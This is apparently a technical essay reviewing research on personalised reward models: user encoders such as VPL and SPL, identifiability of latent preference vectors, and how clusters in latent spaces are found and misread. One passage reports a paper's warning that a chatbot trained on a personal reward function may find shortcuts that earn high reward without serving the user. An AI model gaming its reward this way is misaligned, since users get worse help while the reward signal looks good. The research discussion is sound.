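Kim and Kim test for collapse by reversing every choice in a record and encoding it again. For the video viewer, the reversed record would have 73 clicks on woodworking videos and 27 on crashes. A collapsed encoder returns the same mean and spread for both records. When VPL had learned to separate the two pet groups, reversing the record flipped the sign of the mean but left its size and the spread about the same. The same happens in the toy model of detailed and concise answers, where reversing a user's single choice moves the most probable $z$ from 0.52 to −0.52 and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

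SPL, short for Swap-guided Preference Learning, trains the encoder to behave like this. Let $\mu$ and $\ell$ be the lists of means and log variances that the encoder returns for a record, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ the lists for the reversed record. SPL adds a penalty proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu')\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell')\big)$$

The cosine of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first term is zero only when reversing the choices reverses the direction of the mean, and the second is zero only when reversing them leaves the direction of the log variances unchanged. Kim and Kim set the weight $\eta$ to 0.1, which makes the first term count more than the second.

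After the encoder, SPL also passes $z$ through a series of transformations that turn the encoder's bell curve into a more flexible distribution. Each transformation shifts $z$ using information that changes sign when the choices are reversed, and stretches it using information that stays the same. The decoder then uses the transformed $z$ to rescale and shift the numbers that represent each answer, which gives $z$ a more direct influence on the reward.

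With four types, SPL kept 82 per cent of the numbers active and scored 61.56 per cent, 4.5 points above the shared model. Flipping a quarter of the choices in the data barely lowered its score. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the mirror-image penalty, since removing it lowered the score by about 3 points on the smaller language model but only 0.13 on the larger one. Removing the transformations made the larger model collapse. With two types, SPL scored only about 1 point above the shared model.

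### Why the shared models scored differently

With two types of user, the shared model scored about 50 per cent in Poddar and colleagues' test and 62 per cent in Kim and Kim's. A better language model can't account for the difference, because Poddar and colleagues' shared model scored 47 per cent with the much larger Llama-2-7B. No single reward function can score above 50 per cent on pairs that split users evenly. So Kim and Kim's data must have contained either pairs on which the two types agreed or more users of one type than the other.

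The dataset sizes suggest that Kim and Kim kept pairs on which the types agreed. They list 61,678 training and test samples for two types and exactly twice as many for four, or 30,839 per type in both cases if the types are equally common. Removing the agreed pairs should give different numbers per type, as it did for Poddar and colleagues, who had about 4,000 pairs per type in one version and 7,500 in the other. Kim and Kim explain how they used the scores to pick the winning answer in each pair, but don't mention removing pairs on which the types agreed.

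If they did keep those pairs, the two papers are compatible. VPL found the types when the types disagreed about everything, and mostly failed when the decoder could do fairly well without them. Kim and Kim's version is probably the better guide to real use, since people who use the same chatbot are likely to agree about many answers. For example, almost everyone dislikes an answer with a factual error.

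### Real people

Real users don't fall into two or four types, and some of their choices are careless. They may also answer the same question differently on another day, which limits how accurate any model can be. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark of real users' choices. It draws on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study in which people rated chatbots' answers, often on controversial subjects.

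Ryan and colleagues chose data that should favour personalised models. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that a language model classified as leaving room for personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. They used half of the users for testing.

On PRISM, VPL predicted about 58 per cent of the choices, whether it used a 3-billion- or an 8-billion-parameter language model. A shared reward model built on the same language models predicted 62 and 64 per cent. The difference was larger on Chatbot Arena, where VPL predicted 57 and 55 per cent and the shared model predicted 69 and 68 per cent.

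The comparison isn't a fair test of the vector, because the shared model had far more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the full, unfiltered datasets, since it doesn't need several comparisons from each person. The filtered Chatbot Arena data had only 23 users for training, and the median user had made seven comparisons. VPL would have had to learn from those few comparisons both what people generally like and how they differ. The scores do show that a lot of data about everybody helped more in predicting these people's choices than VPL's estimate of the individual.

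Ryan and colleagues made a fairer comparison with their own method, in which a language model reads a user's past choices and writes a short description of her. They trained the shared model with and without these descriptions in its input, using the same large dataset from all users. On PRISM, the descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy, which changed by −0.1, −1.2 and +0.5 points for three sizes of language model, all within the margin of error.

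The descriptions did contain some information about their subjects, though. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each description matched what its subject had written. When the largest model wrote the descriptions, 56 per cent were judged to match, compared with 46 to 47 per cent when descriptions were paired with random participants. So a few dozen comparisons carry some information about the individual, even if it is too little, or of the wrong kind, to improve predictions.

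### Removing the personal part

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested directly whether personal weights improve predictions. Their model is a version of the reward-factor design. They split each user's weights into two parts, so that the reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x, y)$ is the list of numbers that an existing reward model computes for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $V$ contains the shared reward functions. The weights $\bar{w}$ are the same for everybody, and $\delta_u$ is the difference between this user's weights and $\bar{w}$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives a shared model that is otherwise identical, which avoids the problem with the comparison on PersonalRewardBench.

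Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to 200 people from Community Alignment, a study in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model was 3 points more accurate than the existing reward model it started from. When they set the model's personal parts to zero, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point, so almost all of the gain came from a better estimate of what everyone likes.

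Removing the penalty that keeps $\delta_u$ small did not change this result, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with 250 or more comparisons. For people the model had never seen, fitting personal weights to five answers lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting them to as many as 50 answers was no more accurate than using the shared weights. On PRISM, with 1,029 people, a person's own weights predicted her choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's weights did.

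A null result like this could mean that the method can't detect individual differences. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues altered the numbers representing PRISM's answers so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With no more data per person than before, the model's accuracy rose from 54 to about 83 per cent. The method also worked on 60 simulated people with varied tastes: each person's own weights beat another person's by 40 points. It can evidently find large differences between people, but the researchers say that it could miss weaker ones, or ones that take a different form. It relies on the numbers from a single reward model, which may have lost some of what people disagree about. It also combines those numbers linearly, whereas VPL's networks could in principle find more complicated patterns.

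The result also doesn't mean that people want the same things. PRISM's participants and Chatbot Arena's visitors wrote their own prompts, and a prompt can reveal a lot about its author. If people who ask terse technical questions tend to like terse answers, a shared model can learn this and suit them without any user vector. Eldagla and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their simulation by having everyone judge the same answers. On the real data, the result shows at most that the personal weights added nothing to what the model could already infer from the prompt and the answers.

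Tests on real people give premise 1 little support so far, although none is a like-for-like test of VPL. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares VPL with recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it has only one query from each user, so it is a poor test of an encoder that has to learn about a person from several of her choices. In Shenfeld and colleagues' more encouraging test, volunteers mostly preferred answers adapted to them over a chatbot's standard answers. But some of the adaptations may have been improvements that most people would like. Giving each volunteer an answer adapted to somebody else would have shown how many were.

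### What a gain in accuracy can show

If a model predicted people's choices much better with their own vectors than with other people's, the vectors would contain information about individuals, but that information could be about habits, such as clicking whatever is in the top left corner. If two viewers favour different positions and the model is given each video's position, vectors that encode these habits will improve its predictions, and swapping them will make the predictions worse. The vectors would then pass every test in this section without containing anything about which videos either viewer likes.

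*One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for individual users, warns that a chatbot trained on a personal reward function may find shortcuts that earn a high reward without giving the user what she wants. This can happen because the function is based on a small and possibly narrow set of judgements.

A similar problem affected the code for *LoRe*, the low-rank method for learning personal rewards. Eldagla and colleagues found that it stored the chosen answer in each pair as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the formatting alone. The test data had the same formatting, so accuracy was about 98 per cent. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the format, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model that *LoRe* had started from. They say, citing private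 correspondence with the *LoRe* team, that the bug had affected the published results. Those results therefore can't be relied on as evidence that the method adapts well to new users.

Good predictions can also come from the wrong vector. Eldagla and colleagues simulated people whose real reward functions were known, so they could compare each function with the one the model inferred. Their method matched simulated people to their own reward functions far better than chance, but for roughly half of them, the inferred function was closer to somebody else's than to their own.

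## Whether only one representation fits the record

Eldagla and colleagues could see where their method had inferred the wrong reward function because they had written the right ones themselves. Researchers studying real people have no known preferences to check against, and collecting more clicks helps only if the model allows just one set of preferences to fit them.

A model is *identifiable* if any two different settings of its parameters give different probabilities for at least one possible observation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with two ways of tossing a coin. With an ordinary coin, the unknown is the chance of heads, and enough tosses reveal it. In the second, a computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and shows heads if the number is positive.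 The chance of heads now depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a spread of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 10 with a spread of 20. A better estimation method wouldn't help, because the ambiguity is in the model. Statisticians often settle for a weaker property, in which the data determine the parameters up to a stated set of changes, and Premise 2 requires those changes to be harmless.

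### Turning the axes

Suppose a linear model represents each viewer and each video as a vector of two numbers, and the reward is the dot product of the two vectors. One viewer's vector is $z = (1, 0)$, and a crash video's vector minus a woodworking video's is $(2, 0)$. The difference in reward is $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 = 2$, so under the Bradley–Terry model she picks the crash video over the woodworking video 88 per cent of the time.

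If the modeller turns both lists by 45 degrees, her vector becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the difference between the videos becomes $(1.41, 1.41)$. Their product is $0.71 \times 1.41 + 0.71 \times 1.41$, which is still 2. Turning every viewer and every video by the same angle leaves every predicted choice unchanged. But an analyst who said this viewer "scores high on axis one and zero on axis two" in the first model would have to say she scores equally on both in the second.

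The standard prior can't rule this out, because a standard bell curve in two dimensions is round, so rotating it changes nothing. Statisticians met the same problem decades ago in factor analysis, where they call it factor rotation. A VAE may settle at some angles more readily than others, because its encoder usually gives each number a separate spread and can't represent correlations between them. This is a side effect of how the encoder approximates the posterior, so it gives no reason to think that people's tastes differ along the favoured axes.

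A rotation preserves the distances between people, but in a model without a prior or a penalty on large weights, other transformations can change those distances without changing any predictions. Suppose a viewer is at $(1, 0)$, with one neighbour at $(1.5, 0)$ and another at $(1, 1)$. The first neighbour is closer. If we multiply every person's first number by 10 and divide every video's first number by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the first neighbour is now at distance 5 and the second at distance 1. In such a model, which people are "most like her" depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

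### Nonlinear models

VPL's decoder is a neural network, which can undo much more complicated changes than a rotation. Imagine turning each person's vector by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, 90 degrees at distance 1 and 180 degrees at distance 2. The cloud of people as a whole still follows the standard bell curve. If the decoder begins by reversing the twist, it makes the same predictions as before. But the distances change:

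| Person | Original vector | After the twist |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Neighbour A | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Neighbour B | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |

The viewer was at distance 1 from A and 2.24 from B. The twist swaps these distances but leaves the prior unchanged.

This is one case of a general result. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that if $z$ has at least two numbers and they are independent under the prior, infinitely many transformations leave the prior unchanged while making every new number depend on every old one. Each transformation gives a model that assigns the same probabilities to the data. So if one model had one axis for danger and another for craft, a second model could mix the two on every axis and fit equally well, and the data couldn't be used to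 tell which was right. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any prior that is the same for every record, whether or not its numbers are independent.

Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't make the task hopeless in practice, since real data may have a structure that a well-chosen model happens to suit. They tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true factors, such as an object's shape and position, were known. They used six kinds of VAE, each with six strengths of penalty and 50 random starting points. The starting point and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the kind of model. They found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors, which nobody knows for people's preferences.

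In every example so far, the viewer's reward for each video stayed the same and only the coordinates changed, so a value-learning system that uses $z$ just to compute rewards would treat her identically under all of these models. The different coordinates cause problems when someone interprets an axis, uses the coordinates to measure how similar two people are, or edits a single coordinate to try to change one taste.

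### What would fix the axes

For linear models, one remedy is independent component analysis, which assumes that people's tastes are independent and don't follow bell curves. If two tastes are spread evenly over a square, turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a person at the extreme of one axis must be near the middle of the other. Only the original axes (or the same axes reordered or flipped) keep the two tastes independent. This remedy fails for nonlinear models because the theorem by Locatello and colleagues also covers an even spread.

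Khemakhem and colleagues avoid this problem by using a second observed variable, such as a class label or the time of an observation, which changes the prior. Suppose a platform knows each viewer's country. In one country, both tastes have a standard deviation of 1. In another, the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the distribution unchanged in the first country, but in the second it produces two variables with a correlation of 0.88. Requiring the tastes to be independent within each country therefore rules out that rotation. With enough variation of this kind, the true latent variables can be recovered up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one.

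The theorem's conditions are hard to meet with data about preferences. If the prior consists of bell curves whose means and spreads both vary, the theorem requires twice as many distinct groups as the vector has numbers, plus one. That is five groups for two numbers and 1,025 for the 512 numbers in one of Poddar and colleagues' models. The record must also contain at least as many numbers as the vector, but Poddar and colleagues' encoder typically worked from eight answers. The proof is also for continuous data. Khemakhem and colleagues say that discrete data, which would include clicks and comparisons, need a separate identifiability theory.

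Another assumption is that tastes are independent within each group, which nothing guarantees. If people in every country who like danger also tend to dislike long videos, a model that requires independent axes will find a different pair of axes. The choice of extra variable matters too. Willetts and Paige (2021) point out in *I Don't Need u* that grouping the same data in different ways can't be expected to give the same axes. A modeller who groups viewers by country and one who groups them by age might each get a unique answer, but the two answers might differ.

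Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that changes over time can also help, because independent tastes have to stay independent when one compares this week's value of one with last week's value of another. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to recommender systems in *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation*. In their model, a user's preference at each step depends on her previous preference and on what her neighbours in a social network do, and the changing network supplies the extra variable. They aim to recover the preference up to a separate transformation of each number. But they treat the previous preference as observed, because it can be worked out step by step from a starting preference that they assume is known. The platform does not know the starting preference of a new user.

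Ordinary VAEs may learn more consistent representations than the theory guarantees. Willetts and Paige trained 480 models on three standard sets of images, with ten random starting points for each design, and measured how closely the representations from different runs matched after lining up the axes. Ordinary VAEs were nearly as consistent as the models that Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem covers. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but Willetts and Paige thought it probably too small to matter in practice.

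This doesn't contradict the results on 12,000 models, because Locatello and colleagues compared representations with the true factors, while Willetts and Paige compared runs with one another. Networks with the same design may share a bias that leads them all to the same wrong axes. Still, retraining is an easy test that anyone with a model of users could run. If a viewer's nearest neighbours change with the random starting point, an analyst shouldn't describe them as people who share the viewer's tastes.

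### What choices leave open about rewards

Even if the modeller ignores the axes and looks only at each person's rewards, comparisons do not determine two things. The first is a constant added to the rewards, which cancels out of every difference between them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) relies on the fact that this constant can differ for each combination of user and prompt. Suppose a chatbot's user compares two answers about her tax return and then compares two poems. The model can learn which tax answer and which poem she likes better, but not whether she would rather have the worse tax answer or the better poem. A system choosing which of two tasks to work on for her would need that information.

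The other is the scale. Let $\tau$ be a measure of how erratically a person chooses, and write the Bradley–Terry model as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))/\tau}}$$

Doubling all the rewards and $\tau$ leaves every probability the same, just as doubling both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ did for the computer's coin. The usual formula sets $\tau$ to 1, so the viewer who clicks crash videos 73 times in a hundred has a reward difference of 1 only by convention. She might have a difference of 5 and click carelessly, or a difference of 0.2 and click with great care. This is a small instance of the larger problem of separating a person's reward function from her planner, the process that turns that function into behaviour.

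For one person the convention is often harmless, because the ranking of her options doesn't depend on $\tau$. If she is equally erratic in all her choices, the relative sizes of her preferences don't depend on it either. But the convention matters when a system has to weigh one person against another. Suppose the viewer shares a screen with her brother, who picks woodworking over crashes 95 times in a hundred. With $\tau = 1$ for both, his reward difference is 2.9 and hers is 1, so a system that adds up their rewards will play woodworking. If $\tau$ is 5 for her and 1 for him, her difference is 5.0, and the system should play crashes. Both pairs of values predict the same clicks. By using the same $\tau$ for everybody, a modeller in effect gives more weight to people who choose consistently.

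Poddar and colleagues address the practical side of this problem by rescaling rewards. If one user's fitted rewards run from −20 to 20 and another's from −1 to 1, a robot or chatbot trained on both will mostly learn to please the first. Putting everyone on a similar range prevents that. One way is to replace each option's reward with the average chance that the person would choose it over the alternatives, which also removes the arbitrary constant. On the shared screen, crashes would then score 0.73 for the viewer and woodworking 0.95 for her brother. These scores are easier to train on, but they come from the same clicks and still mix strength of preference with consistency. Stretching everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 would instead count each person's favourite equally. That may be a fair rule for sharing a screen, but it is a decision about how to treat people and doesn't show that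 they care equally.

Other kinds of data could partly resolve this. If the platform recorded how long each of the two users would wait for their preferred video, it could measure the strength of both preferences in minutes. But a minute's wait may bother one user more than the other, so someone would still have to assume how much each of them minds waiting.

### Models with better guarantees

Some models of preference do have a unique answer. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) study an ideal-point model that learns each person's ideal point together with a shared *metric*, a rule for measuring distance that sets how much each feature of an item counts. Recovery is possible because the items' features are known in advance. A colour, for example, has a measured lightness, a position between red and green, and a position between blue and yellow. These measurements fix the colours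 in place, so the modeller can't rotate the people's vectors.

Canal and colleagues first ask how much data the model would need if people could report exactly how much closer one item was to their ideal than another. With $d$ features, the metric that everyone shares has $D = d(d+1)/2$ free parameters, and each person's ideal point has $d$. For $K$ people, the model needs at least $D + d + 1$ items and an average of at least $d + D/K$ comparisons per person. With ten features and a hundred people, the minimum is 66 items and an average of 10.55 comparisons per person, compared with 65 comparisons for a person studied alone.

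Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee success. Suppose there is one item on each axis, all equally far from the centre, and each person's ideal point has the same value on every axis. Then each person is equally far from all the items, so every comparison is a tie and nobody's ideal point can be located from the data.

Real people say only which of two items they prefer. Canal and colleagues prove that, with such answers, the errors in the estimated metric and ideal points shrink towards zero as comparisons accumulate, provided that the items are varied enough and the modeller knows the formula that turns differences in distance into choice probabilities. That formula includes the noise level, so the scale again comes from an assumption.

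They also fitted the model to the answers of 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours, in both orders. The learned metric gave most weight to lightness, as an earlier analysis of the same data had. It predicted choices clearly better than a standard measure of perceived colour difference. With fewer than 20 answers per person, a shared metric predicted slightly better than a separate one for each person, but with many answers the separate metrics did better. This suggests that the assumption of a shared metric was only roughly true. The test could measure only how well the model predicted choices, because nobody knows these people's true ideal points.

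Chatbot answers have no agreed list of features, so models learn the features from the same comparisons they use to learn about people. Kang studies this harder case for the reward-factor design. The goal is to keep *regret* low, which is more modest than recovering anyone's vector. Regret is the reward a person loses when the system gives her the answer it ranks first instead of the one she would like best.

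Kang's condition for success is that users differ enough for their weights to span the directions in which an error in the shared functions could change somebody's best answer. Weights that span every direction are sufficient, which with ten shared functions requires at least ten users whose weights aren't combinations of one another. When Kang's condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Kang argues that without it, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

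The intuition is sound. If the shared functions score length and formality, and no user cares about formality, their choices carry no information about the second function. That costs those users nothing, but a newcomer who cares about formality would get poor answers. (Kang's theorems assume a fixed set of users, so they don't cover newcomers.)

It is less clear that the theorems depend on diversity. Kang also assumes that, in every model under consideration, each user's best answer beats every other by at least a fixed margin. By Kang's definition, diversity fails only if there are pairs of models with nearly the same rewards for every user but different recommendations. A fixed margin seems to exclude such pairs, because two models whose rewards differ by less than half the margin must rank the same answer first. If so, diversity can't fail under the paper's assumptions. The main theorem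 for fixed datasets assumes the margin and doesn't mention diversity.

The simulations leave the question open because all the reported runs with a measured level of diversity used the same problem, which had plenty of diversity. Those runs had ten users and lasted 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Even where the guarantee holds, it is only a guarantee of good recommendations, and two models that are rotations of each other have the same regret.

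### Whether simple values would be easier to learn

A more optimistic argument is that people's values can be learned because they have few dimensions. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on LessWrong, claims that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels, and that alignment would otherwise be much harder or impossible. According to the post, learning values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, and reducing the dimensions to ten would cut that number by a factor of about 200. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

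The numbers come from a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for *apprenticeship learning*, in which a system watches an expert and tries to perform as well. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, each between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, so that the total for any feature is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The system estimates the expert's average total for each feature from $m$ demonstrations. A standard inequality limits the chance that one of these averages is off by more than a given amount. Requiring the combined error over all $k$ features to be small enough, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, gives

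$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the total reward by which the system may fall short of the expert. With the post's values of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula reproduces its figures:

| Horizon | $k = 10$ | $k = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 120 million | 21 billion |

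The ratio between the columns is 177.

This many demonstrations is sufficient, as the post's footnote says ("it suffices"), but the main text calls the number necessary. The number needed is probably far smaller. The post also describes $\epsilon = 0.1$ as a 10 per cent tolerance, but the total reward over the long horizon can be as high as 100, so 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1 per cent. A 10 per cent tolerance would mean $\epsilon = 10$, and the 21 billion would fall to 2.1 million.

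The factor of 177 is fragile too. It arises because the derivation adds up the errors on all the features. If the sizes of the weights sum to at most 1, which is a usual way to keep rewards bounded, the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error on any single feature. A learner that matches the expert feature by feature then needs only

$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

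demonstrations. Over the long horizon that is 12 million for ten features and 21 million for 1,000, a ratio of 1.8. So the bound gives little reason to think that values with many dimensions would be impossible to learn.

It also concerns performance, not values. A system that reproduces the expert's feature totals does about as well as the expert under any weights, so it doesn't need to identify her actual weights. Trained on a record of our viewer's nights, it would play crash videos whether she loves or regrets them.

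Commenters on the post dispute what "low-dimensional" means. The post cites experiments in which a few directions inside a language model accounted for most of the effect of training on preferences. One commenter says that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already encodes a lot about elephants. Another commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck limits how complicated values can be, since a brain with simple built-in rewards can still learn complicated values from complicated experience.

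The commenter's point applies to user vectors. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six reward functions, but this doesn't show that values are simple, because the six weights only describe how people in one dataset differ from one another. Whatever those people have in common is in the shared reward functions, which can be as complicated as the network that computes them.

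The post suggests testing whether predictions stop improving after a certain number of comparisons per person (about 150 if there are ten dimensions). A plateau there would be consistent with simple values, but it could equally mean that the model had no more usable features. Even a low-dimensional representation wouldn't be unique, because a vector of two numbers can be rotated, and a single number can be flipped or stretched, without changing any prediction.

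## What clusters of people in the latent space show

A platform with a million users can't study each person's vector, so an analyst may look for *clusters*, groups of people whose vectors lie close together, and name each group. If our viewer lands in a group called "thrill-seekers", the platform may recommend stunt videos to her because other members like them. Premise 3 is that people really fall into such types and that the model has found them. One reason to doubt this is that two models can fit the same clicks but place different people close together. Another is that even when the distances are settled, the usual methods can return clusters for a population that has no types.

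### How an analyst finds and names clusters

The simplest common method is *k-means*. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, $k$, so the result always has $k$ clusters. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres in random places. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until nobody changes cluster.

A *mixture model* treats the population as several overlapping bell curves, each with its own centre, spread and share of the people. Fitting it gives each person a probability of belonging to each curve, so someone between two curves might have a 60 per cent chance of belonging to one and a 40 per cent chance of belonging to the other. The analyst can fit one curve, then two, then three, and keep the version that fits best after a penalty for the extra parameters.

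Many analysts also identify clusters by eye. They can't plot a vector of 512 numbers directly, so they use a program such as t-SNE or UMAP to place each person on a two-dimensional map, and then look for separate groups.

None of these methods produces names for the clusters, so an analyst usually reads some members' records and writes down what they have in common. Suppose the members of one cluster usually chose the more honest of two chatbot answers. If the more honest answers were also shorter and more cautious, the labels "values honesty", "likes brevity" and "likes caution" would fit the cluster equally well.

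### Clusters in a population without types

Suppose people's taste for detailed answers follows a single standard bell curve, with most people near the middle and no gap anywhere. With $k = 2$, k-means divides them at 0. Each centre is then the average of half a bell curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid z > 0] = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

The two clusters have centres at −0.8 and +0.8, but about 31 per cent of people are closer to the dividing line than to their own centre. Two people at −0.1 and +0.1 have nearly the same taste but end up in different clusters. The centres still look like two types, people who like brevity and people who like detail, and the fit looks good because replacing each person's value with her cluster's centre accounts for 64 per cent of the variance.

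Short records can create clusters that are visible even without k-means. In the toy model of detailed and concise answers, suppose each person makes two choices. Someone who chooses detail both times gets a most probable $z$ of 0.74, someone who chooses brevity both times gets −0.74, and someone who chooses one of each gets 0. Everyone's estimates fall on these three points, with roughly a third of the people at each, although their real tastes vary smoothly.

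Mixture models have a different weakness. If most people watch a few videos a week and a small number watch hundreds, the distribution of viewing has a long tail. Two bell curves will fit it better than one, even if there is no natural break between light and heavy viewers.

A plot can also show no separate clusters even when real types exist. For example, two equally common types whose tastes follow bell curves of the same width produce a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

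### How t-SNE and UMAP change distances

t-SNE tries to keep each person's neighbours close to her on the map. It first uses a bell curve around each person's vector to turn distances into similarities. It makes the curve narrower where people are crowded and wider where they are sparse, so that everyone has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the analyst chooses. It then moves the points around the map until similarities there match the original ones as well as possible. On the map, the similarity of two points at distance $d$ is proportional to $1/(1 + d^2)$, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve.

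This change of curve exaggerates gaps. If one pair of people is 1 standard deviation apart on the original bell curve and another pair is 3 apart, the closer pair is about 55 times as similar. To preserve that ratio, a map that places the closer pair 0.5 apart must place the other pair about 8.2 apart. The larger distance was originally 3 times the smaller one, but on the map it is about 16 times the smaller one.

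The adjustable widths in t-SNE hide differences in density, so a tight group of people with almost identical tastes and a loose group with varied tastes can cover similar areas on the map. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, because t-SNE's objective heavily penalises separating close neighbours but only lightly penalises most errors in long distances.

UMAP works differently but has similar problems. It links each person to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, rescaling the distances around each person, and then pulls linked people together on the map and pushes others apart. With either program, choosing a small number of neighbours can break one continuous cloud into clumps. Clumps can also reflect real gaps, but an analyst has to check for them in the original vectors.

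The gaps between clusters also depend on how the VAE is trained. Training penalises encodings for departing from the standard prior, which is a single round cloud. A strong penalty can merge real types, while a weak one lets the encoder move them far apart. Moving the mean of one latent number from 0 to 10 adds 50 to the penalty at full weight, but only 0.0015 at the largest weight that Kim and Kim used. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on the penalty's weight, and doesn't measure how much two groups of people differ. The prototypes in Koo and colleagues' method make clusters more likely by design.

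### The published plots

Poddar and colleagues include a t-SNE plot of the vectors from their test with two types of user. The points form two groups, which match the helpfulness and honesty types. Each point represents a set of answers from one of the two simulated users, so the plot doesn't show many different people. Every set from the same user follows the same rule, so the differences within a group come only from which questions were in the set.

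The researchers had removed the pairs on which the types agreed and included nobody who cared about both qualities, so the population had a gap in the middle before the encoder processed any data. The plot is good evidence that the encoder can separate two known types, which is what Poddar and colleagues wanted to check, but it can't show that people come in types. They acknowledge that they had to create synthetic data because realistic preference data from diverse users didn't yet exist at scale.

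Kim and Kim's plots have the same limitation, because they show types that the researchers had built into the data. A UMAP plot of the pets test has two separate groups, while plots of the UltraFeedback tests show users merging into one cloud when the encoder collapses. A t-SNE plot shows much clearer separation for their modified method, SPL. Kim and Kim used the types to construct the records and colour the points but didn't give them to the encoder, so recovering them was a real achievement. With two types, however, the clearer separation barely improved the predictions.

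More informative simulations would include users whose weight on helpfulness ranges from none to all, with the rest on honesty. If the encoder spread these users along a line, its clusters in the earlier test would be better evidence about people. If it still separated them into two clusters, those clusters would be an artefact.

Clusters of real people would also be harder to name. The researchers knew what the "honesty" users cared about because they had written the rule. An analyst who found the same cluster among real people would have to work out whether its members cared about honesty, tone or something else that usually went with honest answers.

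### What else can separate people

People with the same taste can be placed apart in the latent space because their records differ in length. In the toy model, a user with one detailed choice was at 0.52 and a user with 20 was at 1.59. That difference could come entirely from how long each has used the chatbot, so an analyst who called them "mild" and "strong" lovers of detail could be wrong.

Topic, language and writing style can have the same effect. VPL's encoder works from language-model representations, which contain information about all three. If half of a chatbot's users write in Spanish and half in English, their vectors could form two separate clusters even if both groups choose answers for the same reasons. A very small training penalty does little to remove such information, even if the information doesn't help predict choices.

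Kim and Kim's method of reversing every choice in a record can test whether clusters reflect people's preferences. Reversal leaves the topic, the language and the number of comparisons unchanged. If a person stays in the same cluster when the analyst reverses all her choices, her place in it can't depend on which answers she preferred.

People may also cluster by what they have been doing lately. *Learning signatures of decision making from many individuals playing the same game* (2023) models 1,000 people who repeatedly chose among three options with uncertain rewards. It uses separate latent spaces for the recent past, the short term and the long term, and the long-term space is meant to hold the differences between individuals. A single vector mixes these timescales, so our viewer might be grouped with other people only because they have all had a week of bad sleep.

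### Looking for features instead of types

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe the answers that people choose between, without first sorting the people into types. They analysed seven datasets of human choices between chatbot answers or online comments. For each pair, they subtracted one text's numerical representation from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents each difference with only a few active features, about four out of 32.

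To name a feature, Movva and colleagues gave a language model five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the two answers. Another language model then used the name to label 300 other pairs. They kept the name only if these labels correlated with the feature's actual values. Analysts who name clusters could use the same check by testing whether someone who knows only the name can pick out the cluster's members.

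"What's In My Human Feedback?" distinguishes *measurable preferences*, the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ, from *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which answer people choose. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the data can't reveal a taste for formality, however strong it is, and neither can any cluster based on those choices.

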